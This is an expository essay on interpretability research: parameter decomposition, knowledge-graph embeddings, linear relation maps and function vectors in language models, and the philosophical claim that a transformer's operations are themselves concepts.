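Sparse autoencoders look for a model's concepts in its activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that one layer's activations can't by themselves reveal the units a model computes with. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features will learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. But the activations could be exactly the same if later layers read the four combinations instead. Similarly, the activations of a layer that represents Paris, Lyon, Rome and Milan can't by themselves show whether later layers read *France* and *capital* separately or read each city as a unit.

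The activations may also contain directions that the model never uses. In another of the post's examples, ten neurons together approximate the function $x^2$, and the next matrix uses only the one combination that gives the result. An autoencoder cannot identify that combination, so it may describe others that have no effect.

Some commenters objected that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes. Others thought it valuable to learn that a model represents red squares at all, whatever units it uses. The post concedes that its examples are not conclusive. But one reply is that anyone who needs the later computation to find the right units is already relying on more than the activations. The post suggests decomposing the weights directly as one remedy.

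*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tried this on toy models, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, as ROME's correction does. But ROME adds a new piece, whereas parameter decomposition is a search for the pieces that training has already put in the weights.

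A matrix can be split into such pieces in endless ways, so the method adds two conditions. As few pieces as possible should matter for each token, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must not change the prediction. To enforce the second condition, an adversarial optimiser searches for the combination that changes the prediction most. Without that condition, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text, made up to give the right output. Such a lookup table would reveal nothing about how the model works.

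The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed 205 of them for an average token. In the attention layers, pieces typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head is often not a natural unit. When the model had to close the bracket in "< u , v", 14 pieces seemed to be enough as long as the researchers kept the others switched off, but the prediction failed when the adversary could switch the others partly on.

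Bushnaq and colleagues also hand-edited one piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its writing direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model produced surprised faces. The edit worked, but a small add-on to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, also worked and had fewer side effects. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case.

The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the pieces that matter for each token, the model predicts text about as well as it did after a tenth of its training. A short search by the adversary changes the predictions moderately, but a search 16 times as long ruins them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much adversarial search a good decomposition should withstand, because requiring complete robustness could rule out sensible decompositions.

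It is also unclear whether the method will work on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A judge model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance. With the paper's own method, which was used on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the judge succeeded 62% of the time. This method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final prediction. It also drops the requirement that unused pieces be removable in any combination, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects in the paper's tests. The resulting pieces are easier to interpret, but the method again relies on the activations to decide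 what counts as a unit.

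## Capitals and opposites: relations as operations on vectors

ROME changes one fact at a time, but "capital of" covers almost two hundred facts. A system could store one operation that turns the vector for any country into the vector for its capital, instead of storing each pair separately. In word2vec, a researcher has to work out such an operation by subtracting one word's vector from another's, while other programs learn the operation.

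### Adding, rotating and multiplying

These programs, called knowledge-graph embeddings, start from the entries of a knowledge base and learn a vector for each item and an operation for each relation. People mostly use them to predict missing entries. In 2000 Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton gave each relation a matrix $W_r$, so that multiplying the vector of the first item, $h$, by the matrix gives the vector of the second, $t$. TransE, from 2013, only adds a vector:

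$$t \approx h + r$$

The vector $r$ is the offset from the analogy tests, except that the program learns and stores it. The same problem arises with *opposite of*, because training TransE on any symmetric relation, such as marriage, pushes $r$ towards zero and the two partners towards the same point.

Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, replaced addition with rotation. Each entry in a vector is now a complex number, which is a point in a plane, and the relation turns each point by a fixed angle:

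$$t = h \circ r, \qquad |r_i| = 1$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A half-turn takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and a second half-turn takes it back, so a symmetric relation no longer forces two items together. Turning the other way gives the inverse relation, such as from capital to country. Relations also combine. If *mother* is a turn of 40 degrees and *husband* one of 100 degrees, a mother's husband is at 140 degrees, which can be the angle for *father*.

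A rotation never moves two different points to the same place, so no rotation can take both Paris and Lyon exactly to France. The order of two rotations also makes no difference, so RotatE can't distinguish a mother's husband from a husband's mother. Addition has the same two limits, but matrices have neither. As an example of avoiding the first limit, if Paris is at (1, 0.5) and Lyon at (1, −0.5), a matrix that sets the second number to zero takes both to (1, 0).

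| Operation | *Opposite of* | Several cities in one country | Order of relations matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition (TransE) | no | no | no |
| Rotation (RotatE) | yes | no | no |
| Any matrix (Paccanaro and Hinton) | yes | yes | yes |

The disadvantage of matrices is their size. FB15k, a standard benchmark, has 1,345 relations and 483,142 training entries. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, its relation matrices would contain over 1.3 billion numbers, far more than the training entries could determine.

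Simpler operations can have the opposite problem from TransE. DistMult, from 2014, scores an entry by multiplying the three vectors number by number and adding up the results, $\sum_i h_i r_i t_i$. Swapping $h$ and $t$ doesn't change the score, so "France is the capital of Paris" scores the same as "Paris is the capital of France".

### One linear map for a whole relation

Nobody gives a language model a matrix for "capital of", but its computation might still come close to one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations. Let $s$ be the hidden state for "France" at some layer, and $F(s)$ the final hidden state from which the model predicts "Paris". Many non-linear layers lie between the two. Close to any one point, however, a smooth function is almost a straight line. The researchers calculated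 how much each number in $F(s)$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. These derivatives form a matrix $W$, and near the starting point $s_0$

$$F(s) \approx Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - Ws_0$$

With single numbers, if $F(3) = 10$ and the slope at 3 is 2, then $b$ is 4 and the estimate for $F(4)$ is 12. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight examples. Because $W$ underestimated how much the output changes between subjects, they also multiplied $W$ by a constant, which was 2.25 for the model GPT-J.

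They then applied the map to new subjects and checked whether it gave the same next token as the full model. In a second test they ran the map backwards. To make the model name Rome as the capital of France, for example, they would calculate the change in the hidden state for "France" that should turn the output from "Paris" into "Rome", then make that change in the model.

| Relation | Map agrees with GPT-J | Edit changes the answer as intended |
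| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to opposite | 69% | 86% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

Almost half of the relations scored above 60% on the first test. Using only an average offset, without the matrix, gave worse results. The map could also recover facts that the model didn't output. When a prompt included two statements that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by the start of the same sentence, GPT-J nearly always completed it with "Oslo". On thousands of such prompts about various relations, the map's top answer was correct 54% of the time.

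GPT-J could name dozens of chief executives correctly, so the low score for that relation comes from the linear map rather than a lack of knowledge. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the worst relations have names of people or companies as answers, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly. Some high scores are also too generous, because only the first token counts. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked the model OLMo-3-7B for people's universities, and its first token was just "University" for 54 of 91 people.

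Rohweder and colleagues found a second reason why linear maps work better for some relations than others. On OLMo-3-7B, the maps again worked for capitals (87.5%) and failed for fathers (7.5%). The researchers took the prompt "France is known for", which doesn't mention capitals, and used derivatives to estimate which words the hidden state for "France" makes more likely. Linear maps tended to work better for relations whose answers ranked higher on this measure, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. A linear map may succeed for capitals largely because the hidden state for "France" already makes "Paris" prominent. The measure predicted success poorly for relations with very few possible answers, such as gender, or hundreds, such as fathers, so the number of answers also matters.

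In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) use a trained probe instead of the estimate from derivatives, which they consider crude. They find that a relation's linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. Hernandez and colleagues had found that wording had little effect, but they tried only four relations.

### What the matrix contains

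$W$ may be less specific than a concept of "capital of". In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that many maps were interchangeable. Maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait all scored about 65% on one another's subjects. This is weak evidence because there are only two possible answers, but the researchers found similar groups for countries and for opposites. They conclude that a map extracts a general property, such as the country connected with something, whether a city or a dish. This overlap also helps explain why they could compress 47 maps, with about 788 million numbers in total, into fewer than a million numbers and get more correct answers.

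If the matrix only extracts something general, another part of the map has to distinguish the capital from the largest city. To find that part, Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and added the constant term $b$ from one relation's map to the product $Ws$ from the other's. They did the same for the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied $b$.

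| Relation that supplied the constant | With its own matrix | With the other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 |
| Largest city | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 |
| Playing position | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 |
| Sport | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 |

With the constant vector for capitals, the map produced as many correct capitals using the matrix for largest cities as it did using the matrix for capitals. The constant alone produced none. So the matrix mostly supplies the model's information about the country, and the constant determines which part of that information becomes the answer. The samples are small, and even the complete map produced only 12 of the 22 capitals that the model itself got right.

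### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a vector with a similar role inside the running model. They prompted GPT-J with ten examples of a task, such as Italy with Rome and Japan with Tokyo, followed by a new country. Only the examples indicated that the answer should be a capital. They averaged each attention head's update at the last token over 100 such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Italy might be paired with Tokyo, and replaced one head's update at a time with its average. If this made the correct capital more likely, the head probably carried information about the task.

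They repeated this for many tasks and selected the 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads that had the largest effect on average. Adding up these heads' average updates for one task $t$ gives the function vector

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

where $A$ is the set of selected heads. The heads are the same for every task, but their averages differ. To test the vector, the researchers added it to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the model, in a prompt that gave a country and no examples.

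| Average over six tasks | Without the vector | With the vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Without examples, GPT-J answered 83% of questions correctly with the vector for capitals, 48% with the one for opposites and 20% with the one for the past tense. These scores cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores.

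The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector for capitals added, it continued with Amsterdam. Across five sentence templates, the model gave the right opposite in 46% to 68% of cases with the vector for opposites, and in less than 3% without it.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted like word vectors. Todd and colleagues took the vector for repeating the last item in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for repeating the first item. The resulting vector should make the model answer "Paris" when given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". It succeeded on 60% of such lists, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. But the same method gave the opposite of the last word only 7% of the time, compared with 25% for a prompt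 with examples.

### The same relation in another format

A function vector for *opposite* might represent only the relation, or also the way the examples present it. Todd and colleagues varied the labels and punctuation in 20 ways and the vectors still worked, but every prompt was a list of inputs and answers. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the format more, presenting seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and causes, as English word pairs, word pairs in another language and multiple-choice questions.

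Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The researchers therefore looked for other heads with a method from brain research. They measured how similar each head's output was for every pair of prompts, and chose heads whose outputs were more alike when two prompts had the same relation, whatever the format. Adding up these heads' outputs gives what they call a concept vector. (The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found are different, as they carry the meaning of a word being copied.)

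The two methods selected different heads from similar layers. Their top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models. In Llama 3.1 70B, even the top 100 heads from each method had only six in common.

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed examples of opposites with English words translated into French. When the last word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation, "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". They then added a vector for *opposite*. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

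| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | starts of "sucré", +31, and "doux", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The French words both mean "sweet", and a bracket comes before the letter of each multiple-choice answer. The function vectors therefore carried over the format of their examples, while the concept vectors did not. A constant bias towards English doesn't explain this difference, because concept vectors from English examples made the Spanish opposite more likely in a Spanish prompt.

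This example is clearer than the average result. Across relations, the effects of concept vectors varied less between formats, but were usually smaller than those of function vectors from the matching format. Concept vectors could strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggested, but did almost nothing when the prompt had no examples.

Function vectors from different formats still have something in common, even though they are nearly at right angles. When Opiełka and colleagues patched one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into prompts of shuffled English word pairs, the right answer became up to 23 percentage points more likely. The gain was at most 2 points in the other direction. The heads with the largest effects again included function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads.

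It is unclear what the model uses the concept vectors for. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the relation for the function-vector heads to act on, or that they may be a backup. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, fits the first suggestion because it found that the vector could represent the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. It also found no stable vectors for *previous* and *next*, whose representations depended on whether the items were, for example, days in a familiar list or letters in a new sequence.

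### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In 2025 Anthropic examined how its model Claude finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for oppositeness were active in all three languages. Other features tracked the language of the prompt. The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time:

- Replacing *opposite* with *synonym* made the model produce another word for "small".
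- Replacing *small* with *hot* made it produce the word for "cold".
- Replacing the language features made it answer in a different language.

Dumas and colleagues had already changed a word and its language separately in translation prompts. Anthropic's experiment showed that researchers can also change the relation without changing the word or the language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) supports the result for language. It traces the choice of output language partly to a small set of features in the last layers, and changing those features replaced one language with another.

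Like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the features in this circuit belong to a second network and may not be the units Claude itself uses. Still, the swaps changed what Claude wrote, which is hard to explain if Claude stores "small–large", "petit–grand" and the Chinese pair as three unrelated facts.

### Selecting an operation and carrying it out

No fixed offset can turn every word into its opposite, yet adding one fixed function vector makes a model do so. This is possible because the model's later layers are not linear. Suppose that a feed-forward layer has two neurons. One becomes active only when the hidden state contains both *possible* and the vector for *opposite*, and it adds "impossible". The other needs *impossible* and the same vector, and adds "possible". If each part counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the activation of the first neuron could be

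$$a = \max(0,\ x_{\text{possible}} + x_{\text{opposite}} - 1)$$

| Hidden state | Neuron that adds "impossible" | Neuron that adds "possible" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *possible* | 0 | 0 |
| *impossible* | 0 | 0 |
| *possible* + *opposite* | 1 | 0 |
| *impossible* + *opposite* | 0 | 1 |

The same vector has opposite effects in the last two rows because the layer's weights contain both pairs. These neurons are invented, and a real model probably spreads this computation over many neurons and layers.

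Todd and colleagues found evidence that later layers carry out the operation that a function vector triggers. Function vectors had their strongest effects when added in early and middle layers and almost none when added near the end. If a vector moved "France" straight to "Paris", it should work at least as well in the last layers, where almost no later processing could change the result.

The researchers also tested whether a function vector works only by making certain answers more likely. Multiplied by the model's final matrix, the vector for capitals favours "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". For capitals, an artificial vector built to favour the same top 100 words by the same amounts gave 58% correct answers, compared with 83% for the real vector. For opposites, the artificial vector gave only 5%, compared with 48%. Much of the effect for capitals could therefore come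 from favouring the names of capitals and leaving the model to pick the right one for the country. That explanation fails for opposites, which can be almost any word.

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which identifies a procedure without containing its instructions. The vector selects "capital of" or "opposite of", and the weights of later layers carry out the operation. The vector is an activation, so the model has to produce it again for each prompt. TransE instead stores its vector for each relation as a weight, and adding that vector is the whole operation. The matrix that Hernandez and colleagues calculated summarises what many layers do together and doesn't exist as a matrix anywhere in the model.

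## The proposal that transformations are themselves concepts

If a function vector only selects "capital of" and the weights of later layers carry it out, part of that concept is an operation. Marco Giunti and Fabrizia Giulia Garavaglia extend this idea to everything a transformer does. In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), the first of three papers, they describe the transformer as a system that "transforms concepts by means of concepts".

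They call the vectors for tokens, from the embedding vector to the last hidden state, transformee concepts. Transforming concepts are the operations that turn one such vector into another. Such an operation can multiply a vector by a matrix, add a second vector to it, or multiply the two vectors number by number. Their third paper, *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), adds that the concept is the operation itself, not the matrix or vector that defines it.

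Giunti and Garavaglia treat each position in a token's vector as a feature and the number there as the feature's value. They write vectors as rows, to the left of the matrix, so multiplying a vector $u$ by a matrix $M$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}[M](u) = \sum_i u_i\, r_i(M)$$

where $r_i(M)$ is row $i$ of the matrix. Each row describes one input feature in terms of the output features, and the result mixes these descriptions in proportion to the input values. An invented matrix with two input features and three output features might look like this:

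| Input feature | *Paris* | *Lyon* | *Rome* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *French* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *capital* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An input that is only French, (1, 0), gives (1, 1, 0), which favours Paris and Lyon equally. An input that is both French and a capital, (1, 1), gives (2, 1, 1), which favours Paris.

If the values $u_i$ are the activations of a feed-forward layer's neurons and the rows are their outgoing vectors, the formula gives the sum that the layer adds to the hidden state. The interpretation has its best support in this case, because the neuron studies of 2026 found that many of these rows are readable.

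### Static and dynamic transformations

Training fixes most of a transformer's matrices, including those that produce queries, keys and values and those in the feed-forward layers. Giunti and Garavaglia call the operations these matrices define static. Other operations are dynamic, because the model builds them from the current prompt. Each attention head builds two dynamic operations. It multiplies queries by a matrix made of the prompt's keys, then multiplies the resulting attention weights by a matrix made of the prompt's values.

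A very small head shows the difference. Suppose the prompt ends in "is" and the head attends only to "capital" and "France". The numbers are invented, and the head leaves out the usual scaling of the scores.

| Token | Key | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| capital | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| France | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |

If the query for "is" is (1, 0), its dot products with the two keys are 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights:

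$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73 \qquad \frac{e^0}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.27$$

The head then mixes the values in these proportions:

$$0.73 \times (2, 0) + 0.27 \times (0, 3) = (1.46,\ 0.81)$$

If "Italy" replaces "France" and has key (1, 1) and value (4, 2), the query for "is" in the first layer is still (1, 0), because it comes from an embedding vector that context has not yet changed. Both scores are now 1, both attention weights are 0.5, and the output is (3, 1).

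A second query shows that the whole mapping has changed, not just one output:

| Query | Output with "France" | Output with "Italy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1.46, 0.81) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0.54, 2.19) | (3.46, 1.46) |

The trained weights are the same in both columns. According to Giunti and Garavaglia, a transformer therefore adapts some of its operations to the prompt before applying them, rather than only applying what it learned in training.

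The amount of adapted material grows in a straight line with the length of the prompt. Each extra token gives every head one more key and one more value. It also gives every layer two more vectors to add to a hidden state, one from attention and one from the feed-forward layer, and Giunti and Garavaglia count these too, since adding a vector is one of their operations. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, keys and values of 128 numbers, and hidden states of 12,288 numbers. The number of dynamic parameters per token is therefore

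$$C = 96 \times \big[96 \times (128 + 128) + 2 \times 12{,}288\big] = 4{,}718{,}592$$

and a prompt of $n$ tokens produces $D(n) = Cn$ of them. For the five tokens of "The capital of France is", that is about 24 million. For GPT-3's longest possible prompt, 2,048 tokens, it is 9.7 billion, or 5.5% of the number of static parameters. The two numbers would be equal at about 37,000 tokens, far more than GPT-3 can process. Giunti and Garavaglia warn that this ratio doesn't measure how much each kind of parameter matters. Exactly half of GPT-3's dynamic parameters are numbers that the model only adds to a hidden state, which most people would describe as part of a vector, not as an operation.

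To illustrate how much a prompt can affect a model's output, Giunti and Garavaglia use a Turing test in which judges talked to GPT-4.5 and to a person. Judges took the model for the human 72.8% of the time when it had a 187-word prompt describing a personality and a writing style, and 35.5% of the time when it had a 21-word prompt. Giunti and Garavaglia don't offer this as a test of their theory, and it couldn't be one, because any account in which the prompt affects the output allows for such a difference.

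### Fast weights

Networks that build weights from their current input are older than the transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the idea to 1981, when Christoph von der Malsburg proposed combining slow weights, which don't depend on context, with fast weights, which do. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a slow network that learns by gradient descent to set the weights of a fast one. The slow network can do this by adding the outer product of two vectors to the fast network's weight matrix at each step.

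Schlag and colleagues show that an attention head without softmax does the same thing. For the prompt with "France", the small head would build the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns the query (1, 0) into (2, 0). With "Italy" the matrix is

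$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns the same query into (6, 2). Each matrix is a sum of values times keys, like the memory that ROME edits, but it lasts only as long as the prompt.

This matrix stays the same size however long the prompt is. The linear growth that Giunti and Garavaglia calculate is therefore a property of standard transformers, which keep every key and value separately because softmax needs a separate score for each token. But a fixed-size matrix can keep only a limited number of tokens separate. In two dimensions, only two keys can be at right angles, so a third token would interfere with the others. Schlag and colleagues reduce this interference by having the network look up the value already stored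 for a key and replace some or all of it, instead of always adding more.

Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge these predecessors. They claim only, and correctly, that every standard transformer uses weights of this kind in its ordinary operation. But in their third paper they also call the transformer a new paradigm with a different principle of inference. Apart from softmax, that principle was available in 1991, and transformers later applied it on a large scale with great success.

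### Context as a temporary change of weights

Another line of work moves the effect of the prompt into the feed-forward layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare two runs of a transformer block on the same token, one with the preceding context and one without it. Let $a_C$ and $a$ be the vectors that attention passes on in the two runs, and let $W$ be the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. In a simplified block, removing the context and changing the matrix by

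$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{a^\top a}$$

leaves the output exactly as it was. This is the simplified ROME formula, with $a$ as the key and $W a_C$ as the new value.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other positions in the text and other blocks. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) adapted the result to the design of Google's Gemma models and tested it on Gemma 3. They prompted the model to give a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt and changed the weights to reproduce its effect, recalculating the change for every new token. The changed model's predictions were almost identical to the original's.

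These results give some evidence that a prompt builds new transformations, but they don't confirm it. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes $\Delta W$, which is part of a different calculation that would give the same output. The equivalence also holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output, so the equivalence can't identify any one of them as the prompt's actual effect. Giunti and Garavaglia's dynamic parameters have an advantage over $\Delta W$ because the model does compute its keys and values.

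The weight change also depends on the token being processed, so in general no single change represents the whole context. In a one-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, Dherin and colleagues approximated one by averaging over many inputs. The approximation worked better on new inputs as they used more examples to calculate it, up to 100.

### Frege's functions and inferential roles

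Philosophers have long described some concepts as functions. In *Function and Concept* (1891), Gottlob Frege split the phrase "the capital of the German Empire" into a name, "the German Empire", and an incomplete part, "the capital of". The incomplete part stands for a function whose value is Berlin when its argument is the German Empire. Frege reserved the word "concept" for functions whose value is always either true or false. For example, the value of "is a capital" is true for Paris and false for Lyon.

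In Frege's usage, "capital of" is a function but not a concept, and Paris is an object, so it is neither. Giunti and Garavaglia's transforming concepts are closer to Frege's functions than to his concepts, because they return vectors instead of truth values. Their transformee concepts are closer to his objects. Frege also thought that functions exist independently of anyone's mind, so he would not have asked where "capital of" is stored.

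Inferential role semantics, which Wilfrid Sellars and later Robert Brandom developed, brings the idea closer to how a thinker works. It holds that the meaning of an expression lies in the inferences it takes part in. Someone who understands "Paris is the capital of France" can infer that Paris is a city and is in France. Giunti and Garavaglia come close to this view in their second paper, *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026), where they interpret each number in a matrix as the strength with which one property implies another. In the small table above, *French* implies *Paris* and *Lyon* with strength 1 and *Rome* with strength 0.

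The comparison also invites a well-known objection that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised against inferential roles. If every inference contributes to meaning, two people who disagree about any fact connected with Paris have different concepts of Paris. Similarly, a training step that slightly changes every number in a matrix would replace the old transforming concept with a new one. Brandom's inferences can also be correct or incorrect, whereas a matrix only determines what the model will produce. After a ROME edit, the weights make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, just as they once made it place the tower in Paris.

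### Whether any matrix can be a concept

In their third paper, Giunti and Garavaglia say that a transforming concept need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. They call something a concept if its role is to specify a way to transform a vector. This definition makes the claim easy to defend, but it allows far too many concepts. A copy of GPT-3 with random weights would have as many static and dynamic transforming concepts as the trained model, because their number depends only on the architecture. That copy couldn't sort things into categories or make inferences, which is what people use concepts for.

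Many concepts also correspond to more than a single multiplication or addition. For example, the linear map that Hernandez and colleagues calculated for "capital of" summarised the work of many layers.

The second paper tightens the definition. A matrix now defines a transforming concept only if its effect on numbers goes together with a matching effect on properties. Let $P = (P_1, P_2, \dots)$ be the properties that the input positions stand for, and let $P_{ij}$ be the property that the matrix entry in row $i$ and column $j$ introduces. The output value $y_j$ and the output property $R_j$ are then

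$$y_j = \sum_i u_i\, m_{ij} \qquad\qquad R_j = \bigoplus_i \,(P_i \odot P_{ij})$$

The operation $\odot$ replaces the input property with the one it implies or, for entries with a special mark, keeps it. The operation $\oplus$ combines the results into one property, and combining a property with itself leaves it unchanged. In the small attention head, the scores 1 and 0 are two values of the same property, one for "capital" and the other for "France". The value vectors of the two tokens also share their properties, so the mixture (1.46, 0.81) keeps those properties, however many tokens contribute to it.

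Softmax and the non-linear functions in feed-forward layers are not transforming concepts on this definition, because they have no parameters. Giunti and Garavaglia require these functions to change only the numbers and not the properties, but it is doubtful that they do. In the invented neuron that adds "impossible", the sum $x_{\text{possible}} + x_{\text{opposite}} - 1$ depends on how many of the two parts are present. After the non-linear function sets negative results to zero, the number depends only on whether both are present. That looks like a different property, and the neuron needs it to add "impossible" correctly.

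The definition also doesn't determine which properties are correct. Someone could relabel the rows *French* and *capital* as *violin* and *enzyme*, or label the rows of a random matrix, and every rule would still hold. Giunti and Garavaglia describe how the properties behave once someone has assigned them, and explicitly leave other theories to explain what makes an assignment correct. This is the symbol grounding problem again, applied to matrices instead of tokens.

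A model's behaviour may not determine which position goes with which property. If an engineer rotated every query and key in the small head by 90 degrees, the query (1, 0) would become (0, 1), the key for "capital" would become (0, 1) and the key for "France" would become (−1, 0). The scores would still be 1 and 0, so the head would give the same output, although each position would hold something else. The non-linear function in a feed-forward layer rules out most such rotations there, but nothing similar rules them out for queries and keys.

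### A vector is also a function

Part of the disagreement about vectors and transformations concerns only how to describe the same calculation. Any vector $w$ defines at least two functions:

$$x \mapsto w \cdot x \qquad\qquad x \mapsto x + w$$

If $w$ is (1, 2), taking the dot product with $w$ turns (3, 1) into 5, and adding $w$ turns it into (4, 3). With a cut-off, such as "true if the result is above 4", the dot product becomes a concept in Frege's sense. A linear probe for *capital* is this kind of function, and people usually call its vector a direction.

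Some transformers use the same numbers in both roles, because their embedding vectors are also the rows of the final matrix. The numbers for "Paris" are a transformee concept when the word appears in a prompt. When the model predicts the next word, they are part of a transforming concept that measures how well the hidden state matches "Paris".

Under Giunti and Garavaglia's rules, the properties of a sum depend on how the addition is described. When a layer adds its output $o$ to a hidden state $x$, they treat $x$ as the thing transformed and $o$ as the parameter that transforms it, so the sum takes the properties of $o$. If the roles were reversed, it would take the properties of $x$, although $x + o$ and $o + x$ are the same vector. They reply that the architecture fixes the roles, but no measurement of the sum could show which vector had which role.

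Even trained weights can be described as stored vectors. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each step adds to its matrix the product of an error vector $e_t$ and an input vector $x_t$. If $W_0$ is the matrix before training, the trained layer's output for a new input $x$ is

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

with the learning rate included in $e_t$. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this equation to treat the layer as a form of attention over everything it met in training. The same layer is one matrix on the left and a long list of remembered vectors on the right.

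Singh (2023), in *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space*, treats vectors as primary in the transformer. In this account, each layer moves a token's vector to a new place, and the model's abilities lie in how all its possible vectors are arranged. Singh concludes that a model cannot learn anything from a prompt, and that the prompt only narrows the set of paths the model may take. Giunti and Garavaglia say that a prompt builds new transformations. Both accounts fit the same equations, and both are compatible with the finding that a context moves different words in different directions.

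They differ on one testable point, whether a position in a vector must mean the same thing in every layer. Singh argues that it must, because otherwise adding the layers' outputs together would make no sense. Giunti and Garavaglia allow the meaning to change from one layer to the next. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs mostly kept their meaning, which favours Singh.

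### An experiment that could separate the views

If two descriptions give the same output for every input, testing behaviour can't show which is correct. Giunti and Garavaglia give an example. To stop tokens from attending to later ones, an attention head can calculate all the attention scores and then cancel the forbidden ones, or it can calculate only the permitted ones. For five tokens, the first method calculates 25 scores and the second calculates 15, but the results are identical.

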